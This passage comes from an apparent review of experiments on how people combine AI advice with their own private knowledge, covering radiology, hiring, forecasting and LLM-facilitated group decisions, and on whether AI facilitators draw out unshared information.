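The figures for unadvised groups again assume independent errors, so the real gap would be narrower. But partial deference is enough to produce a gap in this example, whereas the overseers in the cascade deferred completely. A manager who checked each person's record would see only improvement.

Fügener and colleagues also tested personalising the advice as a remedy. It worked well for both individuals and simulated groups, which makes sense if the damage comes from everybody relying on the same answer in the same cases.

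### When the extra fact made the team better

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) reached a more encouraging result with a similar set-up in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*. Their participants estimated the prices of 15 houses. The AI was a statistical model given each house's street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. One group of people had the same information, and the other also had a photograph that the AI did not have. Everyone made an initial estimate, saw the AI's estimate with an uncertainty range, and then gave a final price.

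| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Without the photograph, people working with the AI did about as well as the AI alone, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. When they had the photograph, they clearly beat the AI. Researchers call it synergy when a team does better than either member alone, and it occurred here even though the people were much worse than the AI at the task overall.

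In the same table, the photograph improved people's own estimates by $50,772 but their joint estimates with the AI by only $12,086, about three-quarters less. The AI's estimate corrects many of the same errors that the photograph corrects for people working alone, so fewer of those errors remain once people have the estimate. Reading the smaller improvement as evidence of displacement is therefore mistaken, or at least much too strong.

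Hemmer and colleagues' figures allow a fairer comparison, with someone who always picked whichever first estimate, her own or the AI's, was closer to the real price. Her average error would be $120,085 without the photograph and $101,110 with it, a reduction of $18,975. The photograph reduced the actual participants' error by $12,086, nearly two-thirds as much. With the photograph, they also achieved more of the improvement that perfect choosing would have brought, though still only 45%, compared with 34% without it. This suggests that the photograph helped them see when to depart from the AI. But they lost some of what they gained by correcting the AI when they moved away from good estimates.

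Their second experiment removed the extra fact and varied the kind of mistake the AI made. In it, 144 people classified 15 distorted photographs of things such as dogs and aeroplanes. Each group worked with an AI that got four of the 15 wrong. The first AI tended to fail on pictures that people also found hard. The researchers had trained the second to do well on the hard pictures, so its mistakes fell mostly on ones people found easy.

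When the first AI was wrong, people who had been right on their own kept their answer 58% of the time. With the second AI, they did so 89% of the time, and the team's error rate was 14.6% rather than 24.7%. The two AIs were equally accurate, but the second one's mistakes were easier to recognise. With the second AI, the cases in which people should trust themselves often looked different from those in which they should defer, unlike in the opening example, and people mostly kept their correct answers.

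### What separates the findings

The hiring and housing experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Hemmer and colleagues tested whether a private fact helps people who have AI advice, while Chen and colleagues tested whether reading the AI's reasons reduces that help. In the hiring experiment, people who did not see the AI's reasoning gained 18.2 points after receiving a fact the AI lacked, much as people in the housing experiment gained from the photograph. The AI in the housing experiment also gave no reasons, only a number and a range. The two studies suggest that people make good use of a clearly relevant private fact when the AI gives only a recommendation, and somewhat less use of it when the AI also gives a persuasive argument.

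One possible reason is correlation neglect. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, describes work by Dingwen Kong and colleagues at MIT, who modelled how AI assistance can make a person less accurate. This can happen when she doesn't realise that the AI is telling her something she already knows, and takes its agreement as confirmation. In the hiring task, the AI's argument rested entirely on education and experience, which participants had already seen and weighed. Suppose those two scores together weigh 1.0 against a candidate and the fit score weighs 1.5 in favour. The total is 0.5 in favour, a 62% chance that hiring is right. If a participant reads the AI's objections and subtracts the 1.0 again, she gets −0.5 and rejects the candidate. She still gives the fit score its full weight, but she has counted education and experience twice. Chen and colleagues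 didn't test this account and attributed the effect to persuasion, but it would explain why knowing what the AI lacked did not protect people. They would also have needed to notice that the AI's argument repeated information they had already weighed.

Explanations can also help people use what they know. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which explanations complemented people's private information and made their decisions more accurate, although participants undervalued them. An explanation can help in this way if it shows which evidence the AI relied on, because the person can then work out whether her own evidence is new. Participants in the hiring experiment already knew from their instructions which evidence the AI relied on, so its reasoning could do little more than persuade them.

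Whether people answer with a number or a yes-or-no choice may also matter, as it did in the cascade models. Someone estimating a house's price can lower it by $10,000 because of an ugly extension, but someone making a hiring decision can only accept or reject the candidate. None of these experiments varied only this, so it remains a guess.

All of these experiments test whether people use knowledge they already have, not whether they share it or gather it in the first place. When participants had a private fact, the researchers had picked it out and put it on the screen, and in the hiring task they also told participants that the AI didn't have it. The nurse who has noticed that a patient is confused has to realise for herself that her observation is missing from the record, and that it matters, before she can weigh it against the AI's ranking. Chen and colleagues also question whether users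 recognise what they alone know. Losses could therefore be larger in practice than in these experiments. But they could be smaller if professionals are more attached to their own judgment than paid volunteers are to a made-up personality score. In a large experiment with radiologists, the main error was giving the AI too little weight.

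## The case that people give AI too little weight

In the running example, someone who always keeps her own answer gets 100 fewer cases right than someone who always defers to the AI. Researchers who think people underuse AI accept that an overseer often knows something the AI does not. They think most of the loss occurs when she combines her knowledge with the AI's advice, because people do this badly and usually stay too close to their first opinion. If so, shielding human judgment from the AI could preserve people's habit of favoring their first opinion, which already does more harm than good.

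### Radiologists with and without an AI

The main evidence comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and had them diagnose cases drawn from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each patient's chest X-ray, either alone or with an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image, so it lacked the history that the radiologists sometimes had.

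The researchers compared each reading with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists who had seen both the image and the history. This measures agreement with experts, not whether the patient was ill, because many chest diseases have no definitive test. The results were similar when the researchers kept only the cases where the specialists' average opinion was clear.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When one patient had a disease and another did not, the AI gave the sick patient the higher score 85% of the time. A formula that combined the AI's estimate with a radiologist's unaided reading did so 88% of the time. The radiologists' readings therefore added information, reducing the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 15% to 12%.

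Seeing the clinical history brought the radiologists' readings 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. Seeing the AI's estimates produced no detectable improvement on average, even though it shrank the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Distrust is a poor explanation for the lack of improvement, because the radiologists had studied fifty examples of the AI's output and only 16% thought it inaccurate. Paying some of them for accuracy made no clear difference.

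This design also tests crowding out, because it compares the history's benefit with and without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues found no detectable difference, which is weak evidence against the AI having displaced what the radiologists learned from the history. The evidence is weak because the history helped so little that the experiment could easily have missed the loss of half its benefit.

The AI's average effect also combined benefits and harms. Its estimates improved readings when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They made readings worse when the AI was uncertain, and when the radiologist had already been confident that the disease was absent.

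### Why good advice made some readings worse

Extra information should not make a person less accurate on average if she uses it correctly. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled each radiologist's final log-odds as her own log-odds multiplied by one number, plus the weight of the AI's evidence multiplied by another. Both numbers would be 1 for someone who combined the sources correctly. In the best-fitting version, they were 0.88 for the radiologist's own view and 0.26 for the AI's evidence.

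Underweighting alone cannot explain the harm, because a person who moves only a quarter of the way towards the right answer is still better off than one who does not move. The radiologists also made the mistake of correlation neglect. They treated the AI's estimate as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read.

Suppose that one patient in ten has a disease, which gives starting log-odds of −2.20. The radiologist and the AI both detect a shadow on the X-ray, which adds 2.20. The radiologist also knows from the patient's history that he has a persistent cough, which adds 0.85. The AI also detects a faint texture that she cannot see, which subtracts 0.85. Her log-odds are therefore 0.85, a 70% probability of disease, while the AI reports 30%.

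Counting each piece of evidence once gives −2.20 + 2.20 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0, so she should lower her estimate to 50%. But if she treats the AI's 30% as independent evidence, she compares it with the usual one in ten and takes it as a sign of disease. She gives it a weight of −0.85 − (−2.20) = 1.35, most of which comes from the shadow she has already counted.

| How she uses the AI's 30% | Log-odds | Her final estimate |
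|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.85 | 70% |
| Counts only what is new, at full weight | 0.00 | 50% |
| Counts only what is new, at 0.26 of its weight | 0.63 | 65% |
| Treats it all as new, at full weight | 2.20 | 90% |
| Treats it all as new, at 0.26 of its weight | 1.20 | 77% |

The real radiologists behaved much like the last row. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that in 22.5% of readings, treating the AI as independent would move a person in the wrong direction.

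In this example, underweighting the AI reduces the error from counting the shadow twice. If the radiologist trusted the AI fully without correcting the double counting, her estimate would rise from 77% to 90%, even further from the right answer. "People give AI too little weight" is therefore an incomplete diagnosis, and telling people only to give it more could make their estimates worse. The cough, her private information, counts fully in every row of the table, so her final estimate can be badly wrong without any crowding out.

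### Moving a fixed share of the way

The same person can defer to an algorithm too much in some cases and too little in others. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. Participants should have departed from the algorithm when they knew something relevant that it lacked, and otherwise stayed close to it. Instead, they tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weights whether or not they had valuable private information. The researchers call this naïve advice weighting, and found that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

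Suppose an algorithm uses past sales to forecast that a bakery will need 100 loaves. The manager misreads the same sales figures and expects 120. On the day of a street festival that the algorithm has no record of, she correctly adds 60 and expects 180. She always settles halfway between the two forecasts.

| | Ordinary day | Festival day |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 120 | 180 |
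| Her final order | 110 | 140 |
| Loaves needed | 100 | 160 |
| Error | 10 too many | 20 too few |

The same habit leads her to give the algorithm too little weight on the ordinary day and too much on the festival day. A researcher who observed only ordinary days would report that people cling to their own opinions, while one who observed only festival days would report that the algorithm crowds out what people know.

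No fixed weight would solve this, because her own forecast should get zero weight on the ordinary day and 75% on the festival day. But she would be right on both days if she started from the algorithm's 100 loaves and, on the festival day, added only the 60 that she alone knows about.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two remedies along these lines. In their second experiment, they told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This helped people see when to depart from the algorithm, and prediction error fell by 25%. In a third experiment, they steered participants towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for their private information, instead of averaging it with their own prediction, and error fell by 34%.

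The first remedy is compatible with the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues. Participants in that experiment already knew which score the AI lacked, and they read an argument for its recommendation instead of a list of its inputs. Knowing an AI's inputs may therefore help an overseer more than reading its reasons, though no experiment described here compared the two directly.

### When the AI only names an answer

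The radiologists saw probabilities, but many AI systems give only a verdict, such as "suspicious" or "high risk". *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, July 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to such advice. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the process that produces the advice.) The 377 participants each saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice.

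If an estimate above 50% counts as an answer of "over 21", participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so copying it would have raised their accuracy more than three times as much. They left their estimate unchanged in 78.6% of cases. Participants' first answers differed from the AI's in 37.5% of cases, and the accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in about 69% of those.

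Half of the participants learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and how often it was right for people over and under 21. This information made little difference to how they revised their estimates. Participants with and without it came to believe that the AI was right a little over two-thirds of the time, which is too low but still well above their own accuracy. Self-confidence seems to have mattered too, since people who were more confident in their first estimates revised them less. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a fact-checking experiment, where people underused the AI more because they overrated their own judgment than because they distrusted the AI.

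So far this fits the view that people give AI too little weight, but participants who started out nearly sure that someone was not over 21 gave it too much. The AI displayed "Over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not. If its evidence is independent of the participant's, seeing "Over 21" should multiply the participant's odds that the person is over 21 by 2.75. Someone who starts at 45% should then go up to 69%, but participants with first estimates between 40% and 50% moved by only about 8 points. Those who started at 10% or below had an average first estimate of 2.5%. Bayes' rule would raise that to about 7%, but they went up to 32%.

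Participants therefore reacted too little when they were unsure and too much when they were nearly certain, much as in March and Ziegelmeyer's herding experiment. But these participants may have been right to become less certain. They were right only 62% of the time overall yet often reported near-certainty, so they could not have been as reliable as they claimed, and they may have remembered this when they saw a contrary verdict.

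Participants who were already at least 90% sure changed their answer by less than one point on average when the AI agreed with them. This is some evidence against the worry that an AI's agreement gives people false confidence, at least when the AI gives a verdict without an explanation.

Kovach and colleagues also tested the kind of formula that Agarwal and colleagues had used for the radiologists. It predicted the average responses less well than a rule in which people move part of the way towards the nearest probability they consider consistent with the advice, and keep their own estimate if it is already consistent. With the estimated figures, a person who sees "Over 21" moves 41% of the way from her own estimate to 68%. If she starts at 30%, she ends up at 46% and still answers "under 21". Only people who start above about 37% switch to "over 21". This rule resembles the bakery manager's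 fixed share, except that it applies only when the advice contradicts the person. The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 may therefore be specific to advice given as a probability, and should not be read as a general measure of how much people trust AI.

The participants had no evidence beyond the photograph, which the AI also used. The experiment can show how far people move towards advice, but not whether they would have neglected a fact that they knew and the AI didn't.

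### Automate, delegate or correct the weights

If people are bad at combining an AI's estimate with their own judgment, one solution is to stop asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best rule for using the AI's estimate to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the estimate. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and varied the cost of missing a disease.

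For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the rule assigns almost every case to the AI if a missed disease costs less than $100. If the cost is high enough, radiologists read 51% of cases. That division results in fewer errors than having radiologists read everything and saves about half the cost of their time. Radiologists read most of their assigned cases without seeing the AI's estimate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI". If radiologists correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own evidence, the rule would assign them many more cases with the estimate included.

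So researchers who began with the underuse of AI end up recommending that people often judge without seeing its answer. Someone worried about AI displacing human knowledge would suggest much the same for those cases, though for a different reason. The two camps disagree about whether to automate the cases in which the AI is confident, as the rule does.

Correcting the weights is more ambitious, because it tries to keep both sources in every case. The simplest method is to ask people only for what the algorithm cannot know. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compares asking a person for a complete forecast with asking her how much to adjust for her private information. The paper proves that asking for the adjustment makes predictions more accurate when people make random errors, and experiments with students and online workers supported this.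 In the bakery, the manager would report "60 more", and her misreading of the sales figures would not affect the forecast. The advantage is greatest when people use the algorithm's data inconsistently, but it shrinks if they are also inconsistent in using what they alone know. The manager therefore still needs a good idea of how many loaves a festival sells.

An AI can also indicate what it has taken into account in a particular case. Guo and Spiess (2026) show the value of choosing which features to highlight in each case, instead of always displaying the same ones, so that people can see where their own information fits. Kovach and colleagues similarly suggest that overall accuracy figures may not be enough, and that people may need to know how informative the advice is in a given case and how much it overlaps with their own evidence. In the X-ray example, a note that the AI's 30% already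 accounts for the shadow would give the radiologist a reason not to count it again.

### Errors that an average hides

Most of these results concern average accuracy, but an overseer may be there mainly to catch rare, serious errors. If the bakery holds a festival one day in ten, the manager's habit of going halfway produces an average error of 11 loaves. Following the algorithm would reduce the average to 6, so anyone judging her by that figure would tell her to defer. But on festival days, the only days when she knows something the algorithm does not, deferring would triple her error from 20 loaves to 60.

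Automating the cases where the AI is confident raises a similar problem, because nobody then sees its confident mistakes. Suppose the AI is confident in 500 cases and wrong in 10 of them, and a radiologist working alone would be right in 90% of the cases, with errors independent of the AI's. If she decided all 500 herself, she would avoid 9 of the AI's 10 mistakes but make 49 of her own in cases the AI got right. Automation is better if all errors are equally bad, but not if the AI's mistakes are more than about five and a half times as harmful as hers. That could happen if she mostly orders unnecessary follow-up scans while the AI misses cancers.

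Agarwal and colleagues let a missed disease count as worse than a false alarm, but within a given calculation, every missed case of the same disease counts equally, whether it is mild or fatal. Their data contain few patients to whom the AI gave a probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people or the AI perform in those cases. A historical sample also cannot reveal a fault that appears later, for instance after a hospital replaces its scanners.

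Those who favour automation can reply that keeping an overseer to catch rare errors makes sense only if she does catch them. The experiment with faces gives some reason to doubt that she will, since participants revised their estimates in much the same way whether the AI was right or wrong. But they were looking at the same photograph as the AI. An overseer who has read a patient's notes or spoken to the patient has a better chance of recognising the AI's mistake, provided she still sees the case.

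## Can AI bring out what people keep to themselves?

An overseer who has spoken to the patient can correct the AI only if what she learned informs the decision. When several people share a review, each may leave much of what they know unsaid, as participants did in the hidden-profile experiments. One hope is that an AI could draw out more of this knowledge. Software can keep a complete list of what people have said and prompt those who have said nothing, and unlike a human colleague, it has no status or working relationships to protect.

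An AI could bring out what people keep to themselves by joining the group, with facts and an opinion of its own, or by managing the discussion and leaving the facts and opinions to the people.

### An AI with a seat at the table

Zercher and colleagues tried the first arrangement with 81 teams of students in Germany, who had to choose the best of four pilots for an airline. Each pilot had ten attributes. Gamma, the best pilot, had seven good and three bad, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Every member memorised 24 of the 40 attributes: 16 that the whole team saw, which made Gamma look poor, and eight that no teammate saw. The teams then talked face to face for up to half an hour, and earned a bonus if they chose Gamma.

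Some teams had three people. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex, built on GPT-3.5, which held all 40 attributes. In the rest, Alex replaced the third person and held only the 24 attributes that the person would have had. The researchers told teams that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

| | No AI | AI with all the facts | AI with one member's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
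| Teams that chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Teams that accepted the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Unshared facts that came up in discussion | 39% | 79% | 58% |

The 68% is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but it is weak evidence that an AI can get people to share what they know, because the fully informed Alex already had all their information. It recommended Gamma and most teams agreed, even when none of their members had preferred Gamma beforehand. An organisation could copy this only by first getting everyone to tell the AI what they know, which is the original problem.

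Teams with the partly informed Alex were more like overseers, since the people and the AI each knew things the other didn't. Alex's share of the facts was as misleading as anyone else's, so it recommended a wrong candidate. Most teams rejected this advice, but only eight found the right candidate, Gamma, and in all eight somebody had favoured Gamma from the start.

It is also doubtful that Alex got people to share more of what they knew. Teams with Alex mentioned 58% of the unshared facts, up from 39% without an AI, but eight of those 24 facts were Alex's own, and it would list them on request. If the teams mentioned all eight, they mentioned only about 36% of the 16 facts held by people, no more than teams without an AI. If they skipped some of Alex's facts, the figure for their own would be higher. They discussed Alex's unshared facts more than either person's.

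All that discussion did not help the teams choose better. Zercher and colleagues think the teams distrusted facts that nobody else could confirm, a problem that people with private information also face. Teams questioned the partly informed Alex more often and trusted it less. But the experiment cannot rule out a simpler explanation. Alex's facts came with a bad recommendation, which gave teams that spotted it some reason to doubt the facts. The teams also didn't know which facts Alex had, and Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people are better at combining their own knowledge with an algorithm's when they know its inputs.

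With 25 to 28 teams in each condition, the experiment could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between teams with no AI and teams with the partly informed AI. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. Alex mostly waited for questions, but an AI meant to bring out what people know would have to ask questions itself.

### More facts, same decisions

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested an AI that did ask. Each of 281 five-person groups had a ten-minute text chat to choose which of three invented cities should host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city. With each favourable fact counted as +1 and each unfavourable one as −1, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only some of the facts, and on those Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron 1 or 2, so all five had reason to start out favouring Myloria,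 the wrong city.

A quarter of the groups had no help. Another quarter saw one message at the start urging them to share everything relevant. In the others, either a sixth participant or the language model GPT-4o acted as facilitator, with instructions to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to track pros and cons. Neither kind of facilitator had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

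Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Human facilitators, who were ordinary participants and not professionals, added only 0.4, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o may have done better because it called on individuals more often. It did so in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with GPT-4o and 39% of groups without help. These results show only that an AI can get people to say things they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

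The groups' decisions did not improve.

| Facilitation | Groups that chose Eldoron | Groups whose stated facts favoured Eldoron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 60% |
| One message | 21% | 48% |
| Human | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 63% |

The drop from 31% to 23% could be due to chance, but with 70 groups in each condition, GPT-4o is unlikely to have raised the success rate by more than about six points.

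The last column gives the share of groups that would have chosen Eldoron if they had added up the facts they mentioned. Even without a facilitator, 60% of groups mentioned enough facts to identify the best city, but only about half that many chose it. So the larger loss came after people had shared the facts. GPT-4o got people to share some facts they would otherwise have kept to themselves, but the groups did not use all of them.

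Alsobay and colleagues found that each extra point for Eldoron in the facts a group mentioned raised the log-odds of the group choosing it over Myloria by 0.395, while each extra point for Myloria lowered them by 0.734. A group whose facts gave Eldoron 5 points and Myloria 3 would therefore still be more likely to choose Myloria, because the log-odds are 5 × 0.395 − 3 × 0.734 = −0.23. These are correlations, but they fit Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's finding that people think more highly of facts that support their first preference.

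The tally is a debatable standard, since a group might reasonably care more about transport than about humidity. The experiment had no groups that received all the facts from the start, so it can't show how often fully informed people would have chosen Eldoron. Some of the gap between 63% and 23% may be disagreement about what makes a good host city.

### A facilitator that waits until it is needed

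By contrast, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reported a clear improvement in decisions. In the experiment, 138 groups of three chose among three candidates for a professorship, each rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. The researchers told participants that the best candidate was the one rated exceptional on the most attributes. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings, and B and C had three each. All three group members saw the ratings on the same four attributes, and each also saw the ratings on two attributes that the others didn't see. Members earned a bonus only if all three chose A.

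A third of the groups had no help. In the others, the language model GPT-5 checked the chat every ten seconds for new messages and scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be. It could summarise the discussion, nudge someone who had contributed little, or play devil's advocate by arguing for a rival to the emerging favourite. It posted a message only if the best score was above 70. Some of these groups shared one facilitator whose messages everyone saw, while in the rest each member had a private one. The facilitators were given the names of the attributes but not the ratings, which they could get only from what people wrote.

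Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on A. With a shared facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the same number did with private facilitators. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.009 with the two kinds of facilitator combined).

Mentioning more facts seems to account for little of the gain. Groups without help mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about A, and groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3. Private facilitators worked just as well as shared ones, even though groups that had them mentioned only 1.9, which is hard to distinguish from 1.7.

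Córdova and colleagues also counted how many members of each group had, by the end, seen enough to put A ahead. Among groups without help, 60% succeeded if all three members had seen enough, 25% if only one had, and 12.5% if none had. (All three groups in which two members had seen enough failed.) If groups with a shared facilitator had succeeded at the same rates for each level of knowledge, their better-informed members would have raised the overall success rate from 33% to about 36%. The actual rate was 56.5%. For private facilitators, the same calculation predicts 32%, which is no improvement. These estimates are rough, because they rest on small numbers and don't count remarks like "A has three exceptionals", which convey useful information without naming an attribute. Still, they suggest that the facilitators mainly changed what groups did with the facts they had.

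Groups with a facilitator sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement and were much more likely to vote unanimously. Because only a unanimous vote for A counted as a success, a facilitator could raise the success rate by helping two supporters of A win over the third member. That is useful to a committee that has to agree, but it is not the same as bringing out private knowledge, and in another group it could help the majority win over a lone member who was right.

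The summaries probably helped too. GPT-5 had instructions to list how many exceptional ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate. The best candidate was defined as the one with the most exceptional ratings, so each summary was close to a running score. Nearly everyone in the facilitated groups saw at least one summary. Fewer saw a devil's advocate message (56% with private facilitators and 76% with a shared one) or a nudge (22% and 59%). No group was assigned to receive only one kind of intervention, so the results don't show whether the counts alone would have worked as well without the devil's advocate messages and nudges.

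### Why one facilitator helped and the other did not

The two results differ by more than chance would easily explain. The experiment with cities makes a gain of more than about six points unlikely, while the one with professors implies a gain of at least seven. But the experiments differed in many ways.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
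| What members' own facts favoured | The same wrong city for all | A different candidate for each, one of them right |
| How to tell which option is best | Members judge for themselves | The most exceptional ratings |
| Payment | Flat fee | Bonus if all choose correctly |
| What the facilitator knew | No facts about the cities | The names of the attributes |
| When it posted | Every 90 seconds | When it judged that a message would help |
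| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| What counted as success | A correct majority | A correct unanimous vote |

The members' starting positions probably mattered a lot. In the hiring task, the member who knew about mentorship and teaching saw three exceptional ratings for A and already preferred A. If she alone mentioned her two extra facts, another member would see A ahead of C four to three, and the last would see A and B tied at three. One person speaking up could therefore create a majority for the right answer. In the city task, every member began with Myloria ahead by one or two points, so none had a reason to argue for Eldoron.

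This fits the other experiments, in which groups rarely found the right answer unless a member had favoured it from the beginning. It cannot be the full explanation, because groups without help did about equally well in both tasks, at 31% and 33%, although the hiring task had the stricter standard for success. An early supporter may make it easier for a facilitator to help. A nudge can get her to explain her preference, and a devil's advocate can remind the others that her candidate is still a contender.

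Timing may also have contributed. Some participants in the city task complained that GPT-4o repeated itself, interrupted the discussion and made them feel rushed. Its messages averaged 79 words in a chat that lasted ten minutes. GPT-5 could stay silent when the discussion was going well. But Córdova and colleagues didn't compare GPT-5 with a facilitator that posted on a fixed schedule, so their experiment can't show that timing made the difference. Group size may also have mattered, because a group of five has more facts to combine than a group of three, and each member has more colleagues to persuade and less time to do it.

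The clear rule for choosing the best candidate deserves at least as much attention as any of these. Once a summary listed three exceptional ratings for B and four for A, people had little left to argue about. But with a list of pros and cons for Eldoron, five people still had to decide how much each item mattered, and all five were inclined to weigh them in Myloria's favour.

Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time. Córdova and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with members who all start with the same wrong favourite. For now, their result is good evidence that a facilitator can help people who disagree and know what they are looking for, but the evidence that it can correct a group whose members are all wrong in the same way is much weaker.

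### Influence without a recommendation

None of these facilitators had an answer to promote, but *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) still gives a reason for caution. In two studies with 879 people, groups of three spent five minutes at a time discussing how to divide real money among three charities, drawn from a list of nine. The first study compared three AI models as facilitators. The second compared a facilitator that mostly summarised, one that looked for problems such as premature agreement, and no facilitator.

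Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but the typical group ended in complete agreement anyway, which left little room for an increase. It did change where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received a share 5.5 percentage points smaller with the problem-seeking facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points smaller with the summarising one. Luck is unlikely to explain these two shifts (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators, one or two apparent shifts could arise by luck.

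Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators repeated the splits people had proposed, including unusual ones, which made them look like serious options. A facilitator with no opinion can therefore influence a decision through what it repeats. When a group reviews an AI's output, a summary that mentions the AI's reasons three times and the nurse's observation once could have a similar effect.

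Participants liked the facilitators, and nearly 200 comments praised them for including everyone. But people's shares of the conversation were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and the average number of human messages fell slightly, from 15 to 14 per discussion. In the first study, participants preferred the two models that wrote the most, although groups with those models wrote fewer messages than groups with the briefest one. An organisation that chose a facilitator by asking staff which one made them feel heard could therefore choose one that gave them less opportunity to speak.

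These studies provide little evidence about private information, because people were dividing money according to their values and there was no correct split to find. GPT-4o drew silent members into the discussion in the city task, so the absence of that effect in these studies may be due to the task, the shorter discussions or the smaller groups.

### Speaking through the AI

Sometimes people stay silent because speaking is risky, and being asked to speak doesn't reduce the risk. If a junior doctor doubts a recommendation that three consultants have accepted, a chatbot that asks for her opinion in front of them may not help her.

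Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested two ways an AI could help a junior member who disagrees with the rest of a group. They formed 24 groups of four, each with three people in senior roles and one dissenting junior. In one version, the AI posted its own counterarguments to the majority at regular intervals. In the other, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own, so the seniors could not tell whether an objection came from the AI or the junior.

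The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more open and left people more satisfied. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which summarises the same experiment, adds that juniors felt less marginalised. With the private channel, juniors participated more, as intended, but felt less safe and less satisfied. These findings are tentative because the experiment included only 24 juniors. It measured how people felt and how much they participated, not whether their groups made good decisions.

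Disguising a junior's input as the AI's creates another problem when the junior is reporting a fact rather than an opinion. "The patient was confused this morning" is strong evidence from a nurse who was at the bedside, but it looks like a mistake when it comes from a chatbot that has never been on the ward. The teams in Zercher and colleagues' study made little use of facts that came only from the AI, and they could have the same distrust of a person's knowledge if it reached them through an AI.

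An AI's objections can also lose their effect with repetition. In an earlier experiment with an AI devil's advocate, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one participant reported ignoring the AI more and more as the discussion went on, though another, a junior, was glad not to be alone in disagreeing.

Shen, McMahan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Say This for Me?*, built a system for people in the same room. Participants wear headsets that show an animated character sitting at the table. Someone who hesitates to speak can privately choose a point, and the character says it aloud without naming them. Eight of 16 participants reported using it for a point they had not made themselves, compared with three of 16 who had an anonymous text board. But the system generates these points from what the group has already said, so it is better suited to someone who wants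 to disagree than to someone who knows a fact that nobody has mentioned.

### When the group is reviewing an AI

In the experiments with facilitators, people chose among cities, candidates or charities without an AI recommendation. Overseers usually have one. If they all read it before they talk, they may all start with the same favourite. When the recommendation is wrong, this puts them in the position of the five people who all preferred Myloria, a setting in which more sharing did not lead to better decisions. If overseers form their own views first, they are more likely to disagree, as the members of the hiring groups did, and a facilitator has more differing views to draw out.

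It also matters whether the same AI gives the advice and runs the discussion. An AI that recommends discharging a patient and then chairs the discussion of that recommendation could favour it when writing the summaries and deciding whom to ask. Parisi and colleagues found that summaries can shift a decision even when the facilitator has no recommendation to defend. GPT-5 improved the hiring decisions without knowing the ratings, so a facilitator does not need to see the case or the other AI's answer. Withholding both from a separate facilitator would keep it from favouring the recommendation at the outset, although it would learn the recommendation once somebody mentioned it.

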